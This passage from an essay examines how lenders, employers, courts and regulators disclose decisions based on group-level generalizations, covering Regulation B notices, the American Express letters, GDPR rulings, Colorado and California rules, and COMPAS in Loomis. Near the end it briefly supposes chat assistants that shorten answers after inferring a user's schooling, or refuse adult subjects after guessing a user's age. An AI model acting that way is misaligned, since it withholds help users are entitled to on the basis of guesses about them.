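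A group-basis disclosure could read: "You have lived at your address for less than a year. Among our past borrowers, 12 in 100 people in that position did not repay, compared with 5 in 100 of those who had lived at theirs for more than five years." Rosa could then explain that she moved because her employer promoted her. If she sees only "length of residence", she will probably check that the lender has the right date, find that it does, and give up.

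A standard sentence about other borrowers would be uninformative because every refusal notice would include it. This objection applies less to figures for the particular factor, which the lender must have had to set the points for that factor.

Even if Rosa knew about the generalization, she might not be able to make the lender consider evidence that it was wrong about her. Regulation B requires a lender that uses credit history to consider, at the applicant's request, information suggesting that the history misrepresents her creditworthiness, but it has no similar rule for her address or her car.

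The notice is least reliable when the lender has used a trait that the law forbids it to consider. With narrow exceptions, lenders may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A lender that wrote "sex" on a notice would be admitting a violation, so it has a strong incentive to list the next factors instead. Those factors may all have counted against the applicant, in which case the notice would contain no false statement for her to expose. Having to explain their decisions may still make honest lenders more careful, as the senators hoped, but a dishonest lender can appear to comply while leaving out the forbidden trait.

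Comparing applicants' results might reveal the omission, but the data often don't exist because lenders generally may not ask about race or sex except for home loans. A lender may collect this information to test its own compliance. If the test shows a probable violation and the lender takes appropriate steps to correct it, Regulation B lets the lender withhold the results from applicants and government agencies.

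A statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age, provided that age doesn't count against anyone aged 62 or over. A lender could therefore take points off a 58-year-old applicant because of his age. If this were a principal reason for refusing him, the lender would have to write "age" on the notice. He would learn that belonging to an age group had counted against him, but not what the lender believed about people in that group.

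Regulation B also explicitly bans one kind of group-level generalization. Lenders may not use "aggregate statistics" about how likely any category of people is to have children, or to lose income for that reason. The ban applies even if the statistics are accurate and the lender discloses them.

### The American Express letters

In the autumn of 2008, American Express sent a letter to Kevin Johnson, who ran a public relations firm in Atlanta, saying it had cut his credit card limit from $10,800 to $3,800. One of its reasons, according to ABC News' *Some Credit Card Companies Financially Profiling Customers* (2009), was that other customers who had used their cards where he had recently shopped "have a poor repayment history with American Express".

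Johnson said that he had never paid late or gone over his limit, and that he rarely carried a balance. His score on the FICO scale, which most American lenders use, was 764 out of 850. Experts consider anything above 740 excellent. He said he was "completely disgusted, offended, appalled".

American Express disclosed more in the letter than it had to. Under the "how or why" exemption, it could have named Johnson's shopping as the factor without mentioning other customers. But it did not identify the shops, and refused to when Johnson asked. He knew what kind of generalization the company had made but not which group it had put him in. His best guess was a Walmart near his home, where he had first used the card in September.

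He spent more than a month trying to get his limit restored, and pointed out that his business accounts with the company were in good standing. He said an assistant in a vice-president's office told him that she saw nothing unusual and that his complaints were justified. He was still asking for his old limit when ABC News broadcast the story on 28 January 2009. American Express said in a statement for the programme that "the driving factor for any credit limit reduction is the customer's debt level".

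Two days later the company announced that it had stopped using shopping patterns because they were "confusing to card members", ABC News (2009) reported. It now called them a "contributing factor". It also gave its customer service staff new talking points stating that where a customer shopped "was never used by itself as the reason to reduce a credit line". A spokeswoman added that the company had never kept a list of blacklisted merchants. The company would keep using other information, such as the type of lender that held a customer's mortgage.

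The letter and the later account can both be true, because a factor that is never used by itself can still be decisive. Suppose the company cuts a customer's credit limit when he reaches 100 risk points, and a customer has 90 points for debt and 15 for the shops he uses. Debt is the driving factor, and the company has not used the shops by themselves, but without them he would have kept his limit. Johnson would have wanted to know whether the shops were decisive in his case.

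The company could have tested whether the shopping data affected its decision by scoring Johnson's account again without that data. It blamed other shoppers in its letter and debt in its press statement, and neither Johnson nor any other cardholder could check either explanation. Debt is a puzzling explanation given Johnson's description of his finances, though the company may have been counting debts he owed elsewhere.

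In this case disclosure quickly led a lender to change its practice, although it took a television programme rather than a regulator to bring that about. Other lenders could have concluded that they should stop judging customers by where other people shop, or that they should keep doing so and describe it more blandly, which the "how or why" exemption allows.

In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission sued CompuCredit, another card company. According to ABC News, the company allegedly penalised customers for using their cards to pay for marriage counselling or retreading tyres, without disclosing that such purchases counted against them. CompuCredit settled that December for $114 million in credits to customers' accounts, without admitting wrongdoing.

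### How often card companies used such reasons

In 2009 Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to find out how common these practices were. For its *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits*, published in 2010, staff surveyed the 100 largest issuers of bank credit cards and 75 others. They made answering compulsory because issuers with something to hide might otherwise not have responded.

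Six of the 175 had adjusted customers' limits using details of their purchases, or the identity of their mortgage lender, at some point in the three years to November 2009. Only two did so in November 2009. Those two had about 53 million active accounts and cut about 340,000 limits that month for any reason. Information of this kind was at least part of the reason for fewer than 1,900 of those cuts, about half of 1 percent.

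The number for November 2009 was probably unusually low, however. Over the 25 months ending that month, issuers cut the credit limits of about 320,000 cardholders at least partly for such reasons, an average of almost 13,000 a month. The financial crisis may explain some of the difference. But issuers told the Federal Reserve that bad publicity had deterred them from adopting such practices, which supports the idea that disclosure can discourage lenders from relying on group-level generalizations.

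The issuers took these counts from the adverse action notices they had sent, which list up to four main reasons. A customer whose shopping lowered her score wouldn't be counted if it was only the fifth most important factor, or if the issuer had improperly left it off her notice. The survey is therefore good evidence of how often issuers gave such reasons, but weaker evidence of how often they used them.

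Issuers that used purchase data mostly relied on broad categories, such as hardware stores, and general locations. This is consistent with American Express's denial that it kept a list of merchants, and suggests that some customers were placed in very broad reference classes. The Federal Reserve could not establish whether the practices hurt minority customers more than others, partly because Regulation B stops card issuers from recording race. It warned Congress that a ban on the practices might prevent better ways of managing risk.

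### Guidance on AI, issued and withdrawn

Rosa's lender can read her reasons off a table of points. A lender that uses machine learning may have no such table, a problem the CFPB addressed in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they may not use an algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. A footnote covers methods that estimate, after a decision, how much each factor contributed to the model's output. Because these methods only approximate the model, lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may not be possible for the most opaque models.

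The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to choose the closest reason from the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample notices if it wasn't the true one. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to give details such as the type of establishment or its location, because "purchasing history" is too vague.

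On that reading, American Express would have had to tell Johnson more about the shops, but still would not have had to mention the other customers. The circular did not change the "how or why" exemption, which, according to a footnote, may make it even more important to name the factor precisely.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal has a limited legal effect because the 2023 circular describes such documents as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements. The rules they interpret are still in the Act and the regulation, which contain no exception for complicated technology. But lenders and applicants have lost the worked examples. A lender could now argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough, and a court would have to decide without the CFPB's view to guide it.

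### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The CFPB made a larger change on 22 April 2026, when it published a rule ending disparate-impact liability under Regulation B. Disparate impact occurs when a lender applies the same policy to everyone but the policy hurts one group more. For almost 50 years the regulation had treated this as a possible violation, unless the policy served a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet as well in a less harmful way. Since 21 July 2026 the regulation has stated that the Act contains no such test. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the rule, sets out the old and new wording.

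Under the CFPB's new interpretation, a factor that looks neutral is unlawful only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected trait. Hellman sorts definitions of a proxy into families, and the CFPB has in effect chosen the one based on intent.

This makes an honest notice less useful to the person who gets it. Suppose a lender refuses Rosa and gives her neighbourhood as the reason. Before July 2026, she could have used that as a starting point to argue that the factor excluded more Black applicants than white ones and served no real business need. Under the new rule, she would have to show that the lender chose the factor to exclude Black applicants, which she can't do from a notice that omits "how or why". The lender also takes less legal risk by naming the neighbourhood.

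*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that applicants can themselves sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and that courts need not accept the CFPB's reading of it. Lenders also remain exposed to disparate-impact claims under state laws, such as those of New York and Illinois, and, for home loans, under the federal Fair Housing Act.

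The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike the rule down. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

The rule did not change the notice requirements in section 1002.9. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, lists the subjects that the rule amends as disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC, which opposed the rule and so had reason to report any cut, lists adverse action notices among the parts that stay the same. Under the version of Regulation B that contains the new sentence on disparate impact, a failed score is still not an acceptable reason, and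 the wording is the same as the CFPB quoted in its 2022 circular. The official interpretation also keeps the "how or why" exemption.

The CFPB did drop a different requirement on 1 May 2026, when it removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders to small businesses have to report, according to the summary on its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* web page. Regulators could have used those data to compare the reasons that lenders gave to different groups of business owners, which no single applicant can do from her own notice.

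## Rights to an explanation in Europe and in US state law

Under Regulation B, an American lender can name a factor without describing how or why it counted. By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data in the European Union, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's highest court explained what a company has to tell them.

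### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a woman identified in court papers as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency replied that its method was a trade secret, but it lost in court in 2019. It had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Vienna court that later heard the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong. The information showed CK to have very good credit, while the actual profile treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

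The agency disclosed nothing more after losing. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the 2019 decision, but it accepted that the agency had done enough. CK challenged the city's conclusion, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

An expert advising the Vienna court gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind such a score. Each of these places a person in a group, and someone told that the factors had "equal weighting" learns very little about how these data affected the result. In an invented example, an agency rates applicants from 0 to 100 on four factors and rejects anyone whose average is below 50. Lukas averages 42.5, so the agency rejects him.

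| Factor | Lukas's rating | Rating for another group | His average if he belonged to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of birth | 20 | 80 (people over 40) | 57.5 |
| Address | 10 | 60 (the next district) | 55 |
| Sex | 40 | 60 (women) | 47.5 |
| Payment record | 100 | none | none |

All four factors have the same weight, and Lukas has a perfect payment record. His age and address were each decisive, while his sex lowered his score without changing the outcome. He could not work out any of this from the words "equal weighting".

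### What the agency had to explain

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone. A company may make such a decision if, for example, it is necessary for a contract, but the person then has the right to obtain human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the result. Article 15 gives people the right to information about the logic behind these decisions.

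The Court of Justice had already ruled in SCHUFA, in December 2023, that producing a score is an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. That ruling dealt with an objection a credit agency might raise, that the phone operator made the decision and the agency only supplied a number.

In CK's case the court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so an agency can't just describe how its scoring is meant to work. If CK's actual profile differed from the result that Dun & Bradstreet had given her, the agency had to explain the difference. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible however complex the calculation was, so sending her a formula or describing every step would not be enough.

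The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used. Lukas would learn that his date of birth and address affected the result, but not necessarily that they did so because of how other young people, or other people in his district, had paid their bills.

The court came closer to a group-basis disclosure in a paragraph about profiling. It suggested that a national court could accept a company's explanation as sufficient if it told someone how much a change in their data would have changed the result. Lukas might then read, "With an address in the next district, you would have passed," which is the kind of disclosure a decisiveness trigger would produce.

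However, the court said only that a national court could accept this. It also left open which data the company should vary. An applicant with a patchy payment record might have passed with either a better record or a different address, and an agency could truthfully mention only the record.

Even a complete list of such changes would not explain why the district matters. One can argue that "principles" covers that reason too. According to the court, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their view and contest the decision, and Lukas can't explain how he differs from his neighbours unless he knows that the agency judged him by them. But the court did not discuss generalizations about groups, so an agency could dispute that reading.

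### Who can check the explanation

CK had already received one explanation that did not fit the facts, so the Vienna court also wanted to know whether she could check the next one. Its expert proposed that the agency disclose a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers. Such a list could reveal how belonging to a group affects a score. For example, if two people on it differed only in age, anyone could see how many points the age difference added or removed.

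But the list would contain other people's data, and the agency considered its method secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a company in this position must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. The court found this incompatible with the GDPR, because a country can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

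This arrangement suits group-level generalizations well, because an authority can compare many applicants' files without publishing them. But it depends on someone complaining, and CK's dispute with the agency had lasted more than five years by the time of the ruling.

The GDPR also gives people the right to have incorrect data corrected, but this would not have helped Lukas, whose date of birth and address are accurate.

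### Svea Ekonomi and the choice between a ban and an explanation

Two Finnish authorities considered how one credit company, Svea Ekonomi, scored applicants. In the first case, the company had refused a man credit for online purchases, and the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the discrimination was based on his native language (Finnish), sex, young age and home in a sparsely populated area. The company had not assessed his own ability to pay, and it defended its procedure on economic grounds.

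In decision 216/2017, dated 21 March 2018, the tribunal called this multiple discrimination and prohibited the company from repeating it. The company would owe a fine of €100,000 if it disobeyed. Telling the man about the four traits would not have satisfied the tribunal, because it objected to their use.

The second case went to Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman and concerned the opposite end of the age range. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a press release that the European Data Protection Board republished, describes an applicant's complaint about the company's assessment, which included an upper age limit. The ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to tell the applicant the logic of the automated decision, its role in the refusal and its consequences. The company also had to improve its general notices, which were too vague for applicants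 to understand the grounds for a decision.

The tribunal banned a set of generalizations, and the data protection ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to explain its decisions and to change how it assessed people. The ombudsman found the age limit unacceptable in itself, because age alone does not show whether someone can or will pay, and noted that the automated process had ignored the applicant's finances completely.

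A ban protects later applicants who would never think to complain, but it works only if someone discovers which traits the system uses. An explanation is one way to find out.

Article 22 of the GDPR also forbids automated decisions based on certain sensitive data, including health, ethnic origin and religion, unless a narrow exception applies. The list does not include age, sex or address, the traits at issue in both countries. For those traits, the GDPR relies more on explanation, and people have to look to discrimination law for a prohibition.

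### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. Someone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of certain systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that sort job applications and, as the trade federation Leaseurope notes, those that evaluate creditworthiness.

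Article 86 can apply even when a human makes the final decision, so it covers decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover. If an employer considers an AI ranking and then rejects Danielle, she could still ask for an explanation. It is less certain that the explanation would mention a group. Her place in the ranking might count as a main element of the decision, and the employer could give it without asking how the system arrived at it.

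The right's start date is also open to argument. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act just beforehand. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems of this kind. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the right already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are in the postponed part. An employer could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

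### Colorado's rule on inferences

A draft rule in Colorado came closer to requiring disclosure of a group basis than anything in the two European laws. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with a narrower one. The new law covers technology that processes personal data to produce outputs such as scores, rankings and recommendations about an individual, according to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It applies when the output materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. From 1 January 2027, an organisation that uses such a system in turning someone down must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days.

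Whether the law applies depends on how much the system influences a decision, regardless of how the system reaches its output. An employer would have to give notice of a ranking based entirely on work samples, but this law would require nothing from a manager who rejected women without a computer's help.

The state's attorney general had to work out the details. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August. It would require an organisation to say when a principal reason for a refusal rested on an inference, to identify the inference and to name the personal data behind it. In the draft's example, an employer rejects a job applicant because of their socioeconomic status, which a system has inferred from the applicant's employment history and location.

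This would tell the applicant what the location stood for, which is the information Vredenburgh found missing when employers treat a credit score as a sign of trustworthiness. It would not tell the applicant how strongly location predicts socioeconomic status, or what the employer thought status had to do with the job.

In another of the draft's examples, a bank sends a customer's debt to collectors based on inferences about how likely the customer is to repay. The bank names location, credit score and payment history as the basis. The customer would learn that location counted, but the bank lists it alongside evidence of the customer's own conduct and doesn't say which factor made the difference. The draft allowed, but did not require, organisations to add statistics about how the system treated other people.

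The draft also made an exception for lenders that had already sent the federal notice of a refusal. Such a lender would have to tell Rosa about her new rights and how to find out which data the system used, but it would not have to list its inferences, so it could still give "length of residence" as a reason.

The final rules may differ from the August wording. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter, reports that the state issued a new draft on 6 October and adopted its rules on 19 November. On 3 December they were still not final. Staney adds that enforcement is on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The court originally froze the 2024 law, according to the legal news site LawFuel, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026),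 that the challenge could delay the replacement too.

### What Danielle could get in Colorado

Under the adopted rules, as Staney describes them, the state presumes that a ranking influenced a hiring decision if the employer saw it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this by showing that someone with enough time, expertise and authority reviewed substantial other information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to the October version on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. That version presumed influence when the ranking agreed with the decision. Crenshaw argued that this confused correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may reach the same answer independently. The objection is logically sound, but only the employer knows what the reviewer read, so it makes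 sense to ask the employer for the evidence.

Danielle would therefore probably receive a notice. If the employer copied the assistant's explanation, the notice would cite her experience and references but not her name. The August draft treated an employer's inability to explain the principal reasons accurately as a violation. To be safe, an employer would have to test the system instead of relying on its explanation.

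A rejected applicant might learn more by asking for her data. The October draft counted a person's final score, rank and any inferences as personal data that the organisation must hand over on request. Crenshaw wanted to limit this to the categories of data that went into the score, arguing that people could use the outputs to figure out how a company's model works. With that change, the applicant would learn that the system had used "application data" but not that it had ranked her seventh or inferred her sex.

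She could not demand a correction of the ranking, because Colorado's right to correction covers factual errors and excludes opinions, predictions and scores. A more useful right is human review. The employer must complete the review within 45 days of her request, and Staney reports that AI may not assist in it. A reviewer who reads her application could correct a ranking that her name had distorted, even if nobody discovered the distortion. The reviewer would also see her name, so the employer should ideally remove it first.

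### California's narrower test

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but cover fewer systems. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only to systems that substantially replace human decision-making. A system falls outside the rules if a person who understands its output reviews that output along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

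If the employer automatically interviews the top five applicants, the system has replaced human judgement, and Danielle, in seventh place, has rights under the rules. If a manager properly reviews all twelve applications alongside the ranking, Danielle has none, even if her name affected her ranking and the ranking influenced the manager.

Where the rules apply, the business must notify people before it uses the system, and the notice must include the categories of personal information that affect the output. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information, including the parameters and the specific output. The answer could reveal that a first name or postcode affected the result. As in Europe, it need not reveal what the business believes about other people with that name or postcode.

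California also requires businesses to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it, with some exceptions. One exception covers hiring systems that assess only applicants' ability to do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wanted to use this exception for Danielle's ranking would need to know whether the name affected it.

### Demographic inputs in clinical software

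A 2024 federal rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services required disclosure about decision-support tools instead of the decisions themselves. Developers of certified health-record software had to let clinicians look up facts about the tools the developers supplied, including whether a tool used race, ethnicity, language, sex, date of birth or social circumstances.

A doctor could therefore discover that a risk score depended partly on race and treat it with more caution. This matters for diagnostic algorithms like those Starr documents. But the entry would be the same for every patient, so it could not show whether race had changed a particular patient's score. Patients would learn of the entry only if their doctor told them.

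In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider programme of deregulation, so a hospital that buys software now may not receive this information with it.

### General chat assistants

Almost all of these rules apply to decisions, so they usually don't cover an assistant that only gives its user advice. They can cover the same assistant when an organisation acts on its output. The table compares the man who asks about his heart with the employer who asks for a ranking, assuming in each row that both live where the rule applies.

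| Rule | The man's question | Danielle's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | No, nobody is deciding anything about him | Yes, if the ranking in effect settles who gets an interview |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, for the same reason | Yes, once it applies, if the assistant counts as a high-risk hiring system |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | No | Probably, unless an exclusion applies |
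| California's rules | No | Only if no human properly reviews the ranking |
| Clinical software rule | No, the assistant is not part of certified health-record software | No |

Colorado's exclusions could matter a great deal. The Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) lists certain natural-language tools, calculators and databases among the products that the law's definition excludes. But under the August draft, the law would clearly cover some language models. In the draft's example, a company that builds an application on someone else's model and sells it for use in consequential decisions would have to collect the model developer's documentation and pass it on to its customers.

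The tenant has even less protection than Danielle because no organisation has made a decision about her, although the assistant's shortened answer may cost her the deposit. If she lived in the EU, she could use Article 15 to ask the assistant's provider for the personal data it holds about her, which can include data the company generated itself. The response should include any saved note reading "limited schooling". If the model made that guess only in its internal computation while writing the answer, the provider may have no record to send her. Even a saved note would not show her which exceptions the assistant had left out.

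Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does apply directly to chat assistants. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists its main requirements. Operators must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and may not present its output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. The 58-year-old man would know that no doctor had assessed him, but he could still mistake the 3 percent for a figure about his own heart.

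The same law requires operators to estimate their users' ages. An assistant that estimates age from a user's spelling or interests relies on what is typical of an age group, and it may then refuse subjects it would discuss with an adult. An adult it mistakes for a teenager would have good reason to want to know. The attorney general's list of requirements does not include telling users which age group the assistant has put them in.

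## Warnings to judges that a risk score describes a group

Laws on credit, hiring and automated decisions mostly give people an explanation after a decision about them, but Wisconsin's criminal courts warn the judge before sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score only if a written warning came with it. The warning includes the statement that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and "not a particular high-risk individual", which is very close to disclosing that a conclusion rests on group-level generalization.

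### The score and the five cautions

The scores came from COMPAS, a program the company Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for the risk that the person will reoffend before trial, reoffend in general or commit a violent crime. It bases the scores on a comparison with people who have similar histories. Northpointe treats the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

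This comparison can greatly affect an offender's violence score. According to Wisconsin's Department of Corrections, an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10 percent of cases and encourages them to override it.

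Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee a traffic officer. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge refused him probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his history on supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis could check the 21 answers listed in the COMPAS report, such as his twelve earlier arrests, but he couldn't check how much each answer had counted toward his scores.

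Loomis argued that the score violated his right to an individual sentence. The supreme court disagreed, reasoning that a score considered alongside other evidence gives the judge more information about the defendant. But it ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required any report containing a score to list these limits and five cautions:

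- Northpointe's claim of trade secrecy has prevented disclosure of how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores are based on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
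- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected the list to change as new research appeared, but at any given time the wording is the same for every defendant.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the sentence. A judge can skim a printed caution, but would have to think about the score to write such an explanation. Abrahamson described the lack of information about COMPAS as an obstacle. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief on the subject.

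Loomis's sentence stood even though his judge had never seen the five cautions. The judge had said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score, and the supreme court accepted this. Nobody can check that claim, because the judge can't forget the score and sentence Loomis again, whereas a lender could check a similar claim by rerunning its program.

### Sex as an input that the warning leaves out

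Both sides agreed that COMPAS took sex into account but disagreed about how. Loomis argued that it treated sex as a factor in crime. The state said that COMPAS used the same questions for men and women and then compared each offender with others of the same sex.

One of these two methods could raise a man's score and the other lower it. Suppose a man and a woman both give answers worth 30 risk points. If the program adds 5 points for being male, the man gets the higher score. But suppose it ranks people against their own sex, and men usually have more points than women. Then 30 points might place the man in the middle of the men, for a score of 5, and the woman near the top of the women, for a score of 9. Loomis's sex may therefore have raised or lowered his score, and the court ruled without finding out which.

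The court accepted sex as an input because it "promotes accuracy". Men reoffend more often than women on average, and the court reasoned that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both. That argument fits a program that adds points for being male, but it fits less well if the program ranks people against their own sex. A woman's 9 and a man's 9 could then stand for quite different rates of reoffending, and a judge who didn't know this might treat them as equal.

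A judge who reads the five cautions would not learn from them that COMPAS uses sex. The caution about group data doesn't list any traits. If the court was right that using sex makes the scores more accurate, that is a reason to use it, but not to leave it out of the warning. One more sentence would have been enough, such as "A woman with the same answers would have scored 6" (the number is invented).

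Loomis also argued that an accurate generalization about sex can still be unconstitutional. He relied on *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case about an Oklahoma law that banned the sale of weak beer to men under 21 and women under 18. Oklahoma defended the law with statistics, but the US Supreme Court struck it down, holding that equal protection still applies despite "loose-fitting generalities concerning the drinking tendencies of aggregate groups".

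The Wisconsin court did not decide whether this reasoning applies to risk scores, because Loomis had claimed a violation of due process, not equal protection. His claim required him to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had actually relied on sex. The judge had mentioned the score but not Loomis's sex, and because the formula was secret, Loomis could not show how his sex had affected the score. Disclosing that effect would have given him some of the evidence he lacked.

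### Whether the caution is true

In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke made a statistical case for a caution about group data similar to the court's. They examined the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a 12-item test that sorts offenders into nine categories of rising risk. For each category, they calculated a margin of error for the group and another for a single member. The margins for single members were so wide that the researchers called the test results "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

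They used a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a share p of n people reoffended, the 95 percent range for the true share is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people (35 percent) committed further violence. With n = 116, the formula gives a range of 27 to 44 percent. To calculate a range for an individual, Hart, Michie and Cooke kept the 35 percent but set n to 1, which gives 3 to 91 percent.

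Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, replied that the formula is meaningless when someone replaces the real number of people with 1. They also asked what "individual risk" could mean if all anyone knows about a person is their category. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, illustrated the absurdity with another test, which had a category in which 13 percent of people reoffended. Setting the number of people in that category to 1 describes a sample in which 0.13 of a person reoffended and 0.87 did not.

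An example that Hart, Michie and Cooke used to support their argument shows where it went wrong. A player draws one card from a full deck and wins unless it is a diamond. They gave the chance of winning a single draw as 75 percent, with a range of 12 to 99 percent. But 39 of the 52 cards win, so the chance is exactly 75 percent, and the player is uncertain only about which card will be drawn.

The table compares the two original ranges with the range that Imrey and Dawid calculated for the group. Their range is usually narrower because they used the trend across all nine categories instead of treating each category separately.

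| Category | People | Violent again | Group range, Hart and colleagues | "Individual" range, Hart and colleagues | Group range, Imrey and Dawid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 71 | 8% | 4–17% | 0–82% | 5–10% |
| 5 | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% | 27–35% |
| 8 | 29 | 76% | 58–88% | 12–99% | 66–80% |

Mossman and Sellke added that a court has to choose anyway. Suppose the law allows preventive confinement when the risk is above 40 percent. A person in category 5 has an estimated risk of 35 percent, but the group's true rate could be as high as 44 percent. Releasing the person is still the sensible choice, because the best estimate is below the threshold. In their view, unknown differences between members of the category should not affect that choice. This is right once the court has to decide, but until then such differences are a reason to look for more evidence, as with the man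 of 58.

Hart, Michie and Cooke were right that members of a category may differ in risk, but Imrey and Dawid explain why researchers can't tell from the data by how much. They imagine two populations in which 60 percent of people reoffend. In one, everybody has a 60 percent risk, while in the other, 60 percent of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If researchers follow two people picked at random from either population, the chance is 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) that both reoffend, 0.48 that exactly one does, and 0.16 that neither does. Larger samples don't help, because the two populations produce the same pattern of outcomes as long as each person is observed only once.

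Observing each person repeatedly would distinguish the two populations. Most people in the first would have mixed results, while each person in the second would behave the same way every time. Researchers can make such repeated observations of migraines or epileptic seizures, but no court would repeatedly release someone to see how often they commit a violent crime.

The caution is therefore correct that the scores are based on group data, but its conclusion is too strong. In the first population, everyone in the group is high-risk, so the score does identify particular high-risk individuals. In the second, the label is badly wrong about 40 people in every 100. The data cannot show which population is closer to the truth. A more accurate caution would be: "Of every 100 people with this score, about 60 reoffended. The score cannot show whether this defendant's risk is higher or lower than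 that." This would also give the judge the base rate, which neither the original caution nor a score from one to ten provides.

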